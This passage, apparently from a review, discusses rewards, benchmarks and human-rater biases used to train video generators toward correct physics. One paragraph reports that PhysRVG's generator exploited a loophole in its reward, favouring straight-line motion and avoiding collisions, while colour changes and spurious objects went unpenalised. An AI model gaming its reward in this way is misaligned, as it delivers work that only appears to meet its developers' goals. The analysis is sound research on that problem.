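A reward based on one reference clip also treats one outcome as correct when several may be possible. Suppose a camera half a metre above the floor films a dropped object along a line of sight that rises half a metre for every metre of horizontal distance. If the object is one metre away, it starts one metre up and lands after 0.45 seconds. If it is three metres away and three times as large, it looks the same in the picture, but it starts two metres up and lands after 0.64 seconds. A generator given only the picture doesn't have enough information to determine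 which is right.

Li and colleagues tested how their model handled this scale ambiguity by training it on a wider range of scenes and generating 128 videos from each of 50 pictures. The falls they examined were consistent with a real fall from some height and distance, but the spread of landing times was wrong for all 50 pictures. A robot that plans around uncertain outcomes needs the right spread, even though one believable fall is enough for a film-maker.

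### Testing a generator on clips it didn't make

In *LikePhys*, Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues (2025) test generators on simulated clips instead of measuring generated motion. They simulate pairs of clips that look alike, one valid and one with a deliberate violation of physics, such as water flowing backwards or a ball bouncing higher than it should. Like Hassan and colleagues, they add noise to both clips and check which one the generator restores more accurately. The error rate is the share of pairs in which the generator does no better on the valid clip, so guessing would give 50%.

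Twelve generators had average error rates between 43.6% and 60.8%. On dropped balls, the lowest error rate was 38.3%, and the generator with the best overall average had an error rate of 51.7%. Hassan and colleagues' generator did much better, but it compared real videos with generated ones and may have distinguished them by appearance. Yuan and colleagues ruled out that shortcut, although their simulated clips may differ from the training data of generators trained mostly on real video.

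Eight of the twelve generators ranked the invalid clip above the valid one in more than three-quarters of the pairs showing waving cloth. Guessing would give an error rate of about 50%, so something other than physics probably made the invalid clips easier to restore.

The test includes cloth, water and shadows, which are hard to track. A developer could also run it before and after preference training to see whether a generator had lost physical knowledge. This would require pairs with subtler violations, such as gravity of 7 instead of 9.81 metres per second squared.

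### Comparing a clip with real footage

Real recordings avoid a simulator's mistakes. For the Physics-IQ benchmark in *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles*, researchers filmed 66 set-ups twice from each of three fixed angles. Software marks the pixels that change noticeably between frames, then calculates the overlap between the real and generated movement:

overlap = area that moves in both videos / area that moves in either

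One score compares only where things moved, not when. Another checks for movement in the same place at the same time, and a third accounts for how often each place was active. A fourth compares the pixels' colours directly. A score of 100% represents the match between the two real takes, and the best early generator scored 29.5%.

The score that includes timing can be very strict. Suppose a small ball crosses ten separate patches of the picture, one per frame, and the generated ball follows the same path one frame late. The overlap in space is 100%, but the overlap in space and time is zero. A ball six frames late would also score zero, so the score doesn't reward a generator for reducing the delay until the timing is almost right.

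Real footage can show correct physics and still produce a misleading score. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) found problems affecting more than half of the 198 test videos. In 69 cases the text prompt was unclear or wrong, so even a person might not have predicted the outcome. In 59 cases the software had counted movement unrelated to the physics being tested, such as the turning of the apparatus. After these faults were corrected and the scores were combined differently, about a quarter of the pairs among six generators swapped places in the ranking, and the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.46.

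Developers have begun to use such comparisons as rewards. *PhysRVG* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a generator to keep an object's centre close to its path in a reference video, covering collisions, pendulums, falls and rolling. The original generator, which started from a single frame, had an average error of 163 pixels. Supervised training with five opening frames reduced the error to 46 pixels, and reinforcement learning reduced it to 17. Adding more supervised training on difficult clips reduced it to 15. The reward removed nearly two-thirds of the error that remained after supervised training, a much larger contribution than in Li and colleagues' experiments.

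The reward also had a loophole that let the generator favour simple straight-line movement and avoid collisions, so the team gave extra weight to frames near an impact. This produced better collisions in the examples they show, but the average error fell only from 15.4 to 15.0 pixels. Some generated balls still changed colour after a collision, and in one clip an extra ball appeared. The reward measured only the original object's path, so neither fault lowered it.

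In *Aligning Physical Reasoning and Video Generation via Coupled Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) base the reward on a broader comparison, combining the four Physics-IQ measures with a comparison of tracked points, including how far apart the points are and when they come closest together. Their system, CoDance, builds on the smaller version of NVIDIA's Cosmos 3. One part rewrites the prompt to describe what should happen physically, and another generates the video.

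CoDance scored 48.3 on Physics-IQ Verified, compared with 34.8 for the original model and 37.6 after supervised training. Training only the video generator gave a score of 39.3, while training only the prompt rewriter gave 42.0. Much of the gain may therefore have come from better descriptions of events, or from training the two parts together, rather than from improvements in how the generator models motion.

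The benchmark also favours the trained model, because the reward used the same kinds of measurement. Hu and colleagues therefore had the clips scored by an AI judge that played no part in training. The score it gave rose from 42.3 after supervised training to 61.4 after training with the reward. They concede that their reward can penalise valid alternatives to the one recorded outcome, and that matching a recording doesn't guarantee correct physics.

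### Errors in the measurements

Most of these methods need a fixed camera. If the camera pans, the whole picture moves, and neither optical flow nor a map of changing pixels can isolate a falling ball without further correction. Handheld and moving shots, which are common in film and unavoidable for a robot's own camera, therefore need different measurements.

The measuring software also makes mistakes. NewtonRewards is particularly sensitive to them because its formula combines three estimates of speed. If each estimate has an independent random error of about one pixel, a perfect fall receives an average penalty of 6. A flow network can also register flickering texture, a common fault in generated video, as movement. *PhysRVG* had to outline colliding objects one at a time because the software was often less accurate when it outlined both together. Training can make such errors worse, because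 a generator gets the same reward for correct motion as for motion that the software wrongly measures as correct.

Simulations have errors too, but for simple falls these can be much smaller than people's. Li and colleagues assume that gravity is the only force on a falling object. For the polystyrene ball in Padua, dropped from 1.5 metres, ignoring air resistance would put the landing about 0.02 seconds too early. In the fall that looked natural to the students, the ball would land 0.15 seconds too late. Bounces are harder to simulate because the result depends on values for friction and elasticity that the researchers have to choose.

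Reference clips may also come from sources that weren't made to be physically accurate. The videos for *PhysRVG* include footage from video games, whose designers sometimes alter physics to suit players. A generator that copies such a game's collisions could learn the designers' idea of plausible motion, even though no rater compared clips.

The largest limitation is the range of events these rewards cover. NewtonRewards and the rewards in *PhysRVG* apply to solid objects with a clear path, but not to a splash or a crumpling shirt, which has no single path. The Physics-IQ measures work on fluids, but they record only where the picture changes. The two million simulated videos in *PhysInOne* include liquids, sand and deformable objects, and could provide references for many more events. However, *PhysInOne* acknowledges that current simulators may not be perfectly faithful.

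*PhyMotion* (2026) describes a reward for human movement that recovers a three-dimensional body from a video, places it in a physics simulator and scores whether the movement is physically feasible. The body model it uses, SMPL, has no separate finger joints, so the reward can't check how a hand grips a cup.

### Measured rewards alongside ratings

Supporters of measured rewards can answer that a reward can be useful without covering every kind of error. A reward based on tracking can correct the speed of a fall, while human raters flag errors such as an extra ball or a change of colour. The appearance term in NewtonRewards similarly stops the generator from removing the object to satisfy a narrow rule.

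Some evidence suggests that narrow rewards can improve a model without damaging the rest of its output. The *PhysRVG* generator's overall score on a standard video-quality benchmark rose from 74.9 to 78.9, and its score for physical commonsense rose from 0.21 to 0.44. The supervised training and extra opening frames may explain much of that rise, but the new reward evidently didn't seriously degrade the video.

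CoDance provides better evidence, because one of its tests doesn't rely on viewers or AI judges. Hu and colleagues froze the trained model and used its internal features to control a robot. Across two tasks, lifting a bottle and pressing a bell, the average success rate was 22.5% for the supervised version and 41.5% after training on the measured rewards. Each task had 100 attempts from only ten starting positions, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Neither task depends much on the exact speed of a fall, so the result supports measured rewards in general more than their value for correcting errors in gravity.

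None of these teams trained a generator on measured rewards and human preferences together and compared it with training on each alone. The choice of measurement would matter in such a combination. Suppose 70% of raters prefer the half-gravity fall, which gives it a lead of 0.85 in reward. Adding the constant-acceleration penalty leaves that lead unchanged, because both falls score zero. Li and colleagues' optical-flow reward gives the correct fall a lead of 3 in the earlier example. At a weight of 0.5, that lead becomes 1.5, which puts the correct fall ahead by 0.65 overall. With β equal to 1, a generator that had produced both falls equally often would then produce the correct one about 1.9 times as often as the half-gravity one.

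## Correcting human ratings with known physics

Measured rewards work for motion that software can track, but developers still rely on people to judge most of what happens in a video. Developers can use events with known physics to find and correct these raters' errors.

### Control clips with known answers

The most direct method is to hide test pairs in the raters' normal work. For each test pair, a developer simulates two clips that differ only in their physics, so that one is certainly correct.

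Suppose 100 of these control pairs show a ball dropped from 1.5 metres, once under normal gravity and once under gravity 1.5 times as strong. The ball lands after 0.55 seconds in the correct clip and 0.45 seconds in the other. Raters choose the wrong clip 60 times. This is weak evidence of a bias towards strong gravity, because random guessing would produce a split at least this uneven about 6% of the time. The true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%.

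If raters prefer a fall at 1.5 times normal gravity to a correct one 60% of the time, a vote for a clip is evidence against it. Suppose a new pair contains one fall of each kind, but nobody knows which is which. If one rater chooses clip A, A has only a 40% chance of being correct. If three raters all choose A, and they err independently, the chance drops to 0.4³ / (0.4³ + 0.6³), or 23%. This correction applies only to votes about gravity. The same people may be right 95% of the time about objects that vanish, and reversing those votes would make most of them wrong.

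The 60 wrong answers also can't show how strongly raters respond to differences in gravity. That requires a second set of control pairs in which the wrong fall is too slow. A simple model gives each clip the score

score = −k × (gravity − c)²

where gravity is measured in multiples of Earth's. The value of c is the strength of gravity that raters prefer, so it shows their bias, and k shows their sensitivity. Suppose raters choose a half-gravity fall over the correct one only 10 times in 100. Putting both results into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a c of 1.36 and a k of 3.6. These raters notice differences well but prefer gravity that is 36% too strong. If they had instead chosen the wrong fall 45 times in each set, c would be 1 and k would be 0.8, which indicates poor sensitivity and no bias.

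The developer could discard raters who do badly on the control pairs, which would remove careless people but work poorly against a shared bias. Suppose every rater wrongly chooses the faster fall 60% of the time and sees 20 control pairs. About 13% of them will get more than half right by luck. The developer will keep those raters, and they will still choose wrongly 60% of the time. Giving each rater 100 control pairs would reduce the role of luck, but at 20 seconds a video, that would take more than an hour per person.

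Reweighting keeps all raters but gives the more accurate ones more influence. If a rater is correct with probability p on one type of event, and raters err independently, the best weight for that rater's vote is ln(p / (1 − p)). A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, one who guesses gets 0, and one who is right 40% of the time gets −0.4, so that rater's vote counts toward the opposite answer.

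A third option is to correct the reward. Suppose 70% of raters prefer an ordinary clip in which tracking software measures gravity at 1.5 times normal over a clip with correct gravity. The gap in reward is 0.85. Based on the control pairs, 0.41 of that comes from the bias. The remaining 0.44 is equivalent to a 61% preference for other reasons, such as a sharper picture. This subtraction assumes the bias is equally strong in every scene, and it only makes the reward neutral about gravity. To favour the correct fall, the developer would have to add a reward based on measured gravity.

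Control clips are useful only if people judge them as they judge ordinary clips. Vicovaro reports that people rated collisions more accurately with realistic spheres made of recognisable materials than with abstract shapes, so crude controls could exaggerate a bias. *ACWM-RM* (2026) similarly found that automatic judges good at spotting mismatched actions in real video weren't necessarily reliable on generated video. Glitches in ordinary clips may also distract raters from errors they would notice in a clean simulation.

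Some teams already test raters before rating begins. The eight annotators for *CRONOS* (2026), a benchmark of falls, collisions and objects passing out of sight, had to pass a qualification exam. Such an exam can screen out people who misunderstand the task, but it will reveal a shared bias only if it includes events that most people misjudge.

### Real footage beside the generated clip

A developer could also show raters a real recording of the same event beside the generated clip. This should cancel any distortion that affects both videos equally.

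By the same reasoning, astigmatism does not explain why the painter El Greco made his figures unusually elongated. If it had made the world look stretched to him, his canvas would have looked stretched too, so he would have had to paint normal proportions to match what he saw. Psychologists call the mistake in this proposed explanation the El Greco fallacy.

Suppose watching on a small screen makes every fall seem to last 20% longer. A correct fall of 0.55 seconds seems to take 0.66 seconds, so a rater who knows how long real falls take will prefer a clip in which the ball lands after 0.46 seconds. If the rater also sees real footage on the same screen, the real fall seems to take 0.66 seconds and the generated one 0.55, so the rater can see that the generated ball lands too soon.

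A mistaken belief doesn't cancel in this way. Real footage would show the Padua students how fast a polystyrene ball falls, but if the developer asked them which generated clip looks more natural, they could still choose one where the ball falls more slowly. The developer should therefore ask which clip's motion is closer to the footage.

Reference footage could also help researchers find out why raters make errors. The psychologists Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl used a similar comparison to re-examine an experiment in which people holding a rod judged an opening to be narrower. The original participants had indicated the width on a ruler, but Firestone and Scholl asked participants to match it with a second opening. If the rod made openings look narrower, both would have looked narrower and the effect would have disappeared, but it remained. Later results suggested that participants had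 responded to what they thought the experiment was about. Similarly, if raters still chose slow polystyrene when asked to match real footage, a distortion that affected both videos equally could not explain their choice.

Raters' perceptual biases don't fully cancel when the two videos look different. Generated video may flicker or smear, which could change how fast an object seems to move. Apparent speed also depends on size, so if the generated ball is bigger than the real one, raters would misjudge the two speeds by different amounts. Comparing two uncertain impressions also combines their random errors, so the comparison may need more votes.

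A recording also contains details irrelevant to the question. *Physics Question Scene Graph* reports a test in which a language model that writes questions about generated videos was given real footage. The model began asking about irrelevant events in the footage, and the correlation between the resulting scores and human ratings fell from 0.478 to 0.418. People may be less easily distracted, but they would still need to know which part of the recording matters.

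### Real video as the preferred clip

A more radical change is to make the real recording one of the two clips in a training pair and always label it the winner. Nobody votes, so a rater's belief about falling polystyrene can't affect the label.

In *RealDPO*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this approach to improve human movement in generated videos. They collected real videos of everyday activities such as sports, eating and walking, captioned each one with an AI model, and had a generator make three clips from the caption. They then applied DPO with the real video as preferred and the generated clips as rejected. One of their reasons was that a generator's clips can all be bad. In one of their examples, three attempts at the same scene all show badly wrong limb movements, so an annotator has no good choice.

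People then ranked the results of five methods, and Cheng and colleagues converted the rankings into scores. Their method scored 71.0 for motion quality, compared with 65.6 for the original generator, 59.1 for ordinary fine-tuning and 57.2 for training with Liu and colleagues' reward model. This is encouraging for human movement, which viewers know well. It doesn't show that falls or collisions became more accurate, because the final test again measured people's preferences.

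A reward model trained only on pairs of real and generated videos may learn to recognise camera footage instead of correct motion. Real and generated videos differ in texture, noise and lighting as well as physics, so the model could get every training pair right from texture alone. It would then be no help in choosing between two generated clips with different gravity. According to *CoRe*, such a model can rely on traces that viewers don't notice, and the generator then learns to imitate arbitrary features of real footage.

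*CoRe* adds real videos of poor quality, such as ones with static or unsteady motion. The reward model is trained to score good real videos above both generated videos and poor real ones, so looking real isn't enough to earn a high score. Training the generator this way raised its score for amount of movement from 68.1 to 86.7, but its score on a physics benchmark rose only from 60.0 to 61.0.

That remedy is hard to apply to physics, because there is no real footage of a ball that breaks the law of gravity. The closest substitute is real footage with its timing altered. Slowed-down footage of a falling ball keeps the texture of the original video, so a reward model could tell the two apart only by their motion.

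*RDPO* (2025) reduces the difference in appearance between preferred and rejected clips by making real video look more like the generator's output. It adds noise to a real video, has the generator restore it, and uses the result as the preferred clip. The same generator produces the rejected clip from pure noise. Both clips therefore have the generator's texture, but the preferred one keeps some of the real motion. With too little added noise, the preferred clip still looks like camera footage, and with too much, the generator has to invent the motion.

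### A scale with real video at zero

*PHYPROBE* combines human ratings with real footage to train a judge that gives each video a score for how badly it violates physics. A large pretrained network first turns the video into numerical features. A much smaller network, with about a million adjustable parameters, then turns those features into the score. Three kinds of training loss shape it:

- The ranking loss uses the Bradley-Terry formula to give the worse video in a pair the higher violation score. Two real videos count as a tie.
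- The rating loss moves each score towards a human rating. The researchers convert a rating of 5 out of 5 to a violation of 0, a rating of 4 to 0.5 and a rating of 1 to 1.
- The anchor loss moves real videos towards 0 and clear violations towards 1.

The training data contains about 371,000 pairs from seven sources, including 140,000 pairs of real videos. Even if raters dislike real footage of a polystyrene ball because the ball seems to fall too fast, the anchors train the judge to score that footage near 0.

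The table shows how often four judges chose the physically better video. The first two columns compare real videos with generated ones, and the last two compare generated videos with each other.

| Judge | Real and generated, same scene | Real and generated, unrelated | Both generated, same prompt | Both generated, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PHYPROBE* | 98.0% | 98.9% | 66.1% | 75.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.2% | 86.2% | 70.5% | 73.7% |
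| VideoScore2 | 68.7% | 60.6% | 49.7% | 65.0% |
| VideoPhy-2's evaluator | 28.0% | 30.5% | 28.5% | 36.3% |

The last judge's results are worse than guessing, probably because it tends to give whole-number scores and ties counted against it.

*PHYPROBE* almost always ranks real videos above generated ones, but it is much less accurate when both videos are generated, which is the comparison that matters most in preference training. Its scores may depend partly on whether a video looks like camera footage. An test without the anchor loss supports this explanation: accuracy fell from 98.9% to 68.7% when comparing unrelated real and generated videos, but rose from 75.2% to 79.3% when comparing unrelated generated videos.

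The 75.2% may also overstate the judge's accuracy. The test videos in that column came from the same prompts and generators as one of the training sets, although the ratings were new. When the researchers left that set out of training, accuracy fell to 58.0%. For pairs of generated videos from the same prompt, the judge did better when people's ratings were further apart. It was correct on 66.1% of pairs whose ratings differed by at least one point and 77.2% of pairs whose ratings differed by at least three.

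The anchors fix the two ends of the scale but don't test subtle physics in between. If raters give a generated video of a polystyrene ball 5 out of 5 because the ball falls slowly, its target is 0, the same as for real footage of a correct fall. The researchers acknowledge that scores below 0.5 may reflect violations too subtle for people to see, and that nobody has validated differences in that range. They also say the judge approximates how strongly a person would perceive a violation.

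How the judge summarises a video may limit it further. It takes the average, spread and maximum of the features across frames, and none of these depends on frame order. If each frame's features depend on that frame alone, playing a clip backwards would not change its score. Testing the judge on simulated pairs with different gravity, or on the same clip run in both directions, would show how much its scores depend on motion.

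### Whether physics training makes better raters

Expert annotators with degrees in science or engineering, like all of those for *Physion-Eval*, may still make intuitive-physics errors. Vicovaro cites a 1991 study by Sequeira and Leite in which even fourth-year physics students had misconceptions about gravity, including the belief that heavy objects fall faster. Physics teachers' quick judgements about wheels were no better than those of untrained students.

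Some evidence favours using specialists as raters. Vázquez Alonso gave trainee teachers 13 simple physics questions and found that only the physicists were free of the usual misconceptions. Graduates in other sciences answered much like people with no scientific training. This suggests that a general science degree is a poor qualification for a rater, but the study tested answers to questions, not judgements of moving objects.

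In *A coordination class analysis of judgments about animated motion*, Thaden-Koch, Dufresne and colleagues found that some physics knowledge made students worse at judging moving objects. The students judged animations of metal balls on two tracks that began and ended at the same heights. Track A was flat after an initial slope, while track B dipped into a V-shaped valley. Ball B speeds up on the way into the valley and slows to its earlier speed on the way out. Its forward speed is never lower than ball A's, so it wins the race.

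The researchers showed 24 physics students and 26 educational psychology students five versions of ball B's motion and asked which was most realistic. The students first saw ball B alone, then saw the same five motions with ball A, which always moved correctly.

| Students choosing the correct motion | Ball B alone | Both balls |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 50% | 4% |
| Psychology | 38% | 35% |

With both balls on screen, 63% of the physics students chose a version in which the race ended in a tie. To produce the tie, ball B slowed down and then sped up again while still rolling uphill. None of the students had chosen this motion minutes earlier, when they saw ball B alone and the change of speed seemed obvious. The physics students knew from the conservation of energy that the balls should finish at the same speed, but many wrongly concluded that they should also finish at the same time and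 then overlooked the change of speed.

These students were taking an introductory course, so the result may not apply to experienced physicists, but it does show that a little theory can override what people see. It also complicates the case for reference footage, because the presence of ball A, a correctly moving reference, misled the physics students. A recording of the same event should be safer than a different object in the same shot, since raters could compare it with the video they are rating without using any theory.

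Teaching raters about specific mistakes might work better than recruiting by degree. Vicovaro reviews research on science teaching which suggests that students need to discuss their misconceptions and see them refuted. Showing people what happens may not be enough. People greatly overestimate the size of their reflection in a mirror, and seeing the actual size improved their estimates only modestly. A developer could explain to raters that wooden and polystyrene balls land at almost the same time, then use control clips to check whether their choices change.

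### Narrower questions

Developers can change the instructions they give raters instead of changing the raters. Under the guidelines for *Physics Question Scene Graph*, annotators judge each video as if a person had filmed it, without allowing for the limits of AI, and score physics separately from how well the video matches its prompt. These rules should reduce the drift in ratings that occurs as people get used to better video. But one worked example deducts a point because a ball's impact is "slightly unnatural", which leaves annotators to decide what a natural impact looks like.

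The method uses a language model to turn the prompt into an ordered list of narrower yes-or-no questions about objects, actions and physics. For a falling ball, the questions might be whether there is a ball, then whether someone releases it, then whether it squashes the pillow below when it lands. If the answer to one question is no, the method automatically marks the later questions that depend on it as no.

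When people answered the questions, the scores correlated with overall human ratings at 0.80, compared with 0.75 without the ordering and 0.68 when people scored the three broad categories directly. Narrower questions therefore reproduce people's overall ratings better, but those ratings may still be wrong. For example, a ball falling at half of normal gravity would still squash the pillow, so checking whether the pillow is squashed wouldn't reveal the error.

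The automatic answers also conflate physical accuracy with following the prompt. If a mechanical arm never lets go of the ball, the video fails every question about the fall, although it hasn't broken any physical law. Ranking clips on physics alone creates the reverse problem. *When Physical Preferences Meet Semantic Constraints* (2026) found that the physically better clip didn't match the prompt in more than half of the pairs ranked this way. Its solution is to make matching the prompt a condition for using the physical preference.

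Pass-or-fail questions about single clips are another option. According to *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey of training methods, *SoliReward* uses them to reduce inconsistent choices between annotators. They could also keep a mild bias out of the labels. Most of the Padua students would probably pass clips of a wooden ball falling at any acceleration in the range they found natural, even if they preferred one value. But many would reject a correct clip of falling polystyrene, so the stronger bias would remain.

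Asking people to draw on physical experience has produced mixed results. Vicovaro describes an experiment in which people reasoned badly about friction in the abstract but predicted correctly when they imagined pushing the object. In another, just over 70% wrongly thought that a heavier rod would be harder to balance, and people did better when asked how fast it would fall. The best wording may therefore depend on the type of event, and developers would need control clips to find it.

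### Playback speed and apparent size

Slow playback reveals brief faults but makes every fall look too slow. Raters could use it to look for glitches, then return to normal speed to judge the timing. It doesn't fix faulty reasoning. The students who watched the balls on tracks could replay every animation at half speed, and most of the physics students still chose the one that ended in a tie.

A rating tool can accidentally change a video's playback speed. The videos for *Physics Question Scene Graph* ran at 30 frames per second for Sora 2, 24 for Veo 3 and 16 for Wan 2.1. If a tool played them all at 24, Sora's videos would run at 0.8 times normal speed and Wan's at 1.5 times. Identical, correct falls would then appear to have 0.64 times normal gravity in Sora's videos, normal gravity in Veo's and 2.25 times normal gravity in Wan's. Raters would seem to prefer one generator's physics when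 they were responding to the playback speed.

Intara and Gureckis's viewers still preferred fast falls when a gym or a desk indicated the size of the ball, although such cues should reduce scale ambiguity. A size cue could even lead a rater to prefer a fall that is too fast. If a chair makes a ball look larger than the rater had assumed, the ball should cross the screen more slowly, because the scene is bigger. But in Bozzi's ramp experiment, larger objects looked most natural at higher speeds, so a rater with the same tendency could want the ball to fall faster after recognising its true size.
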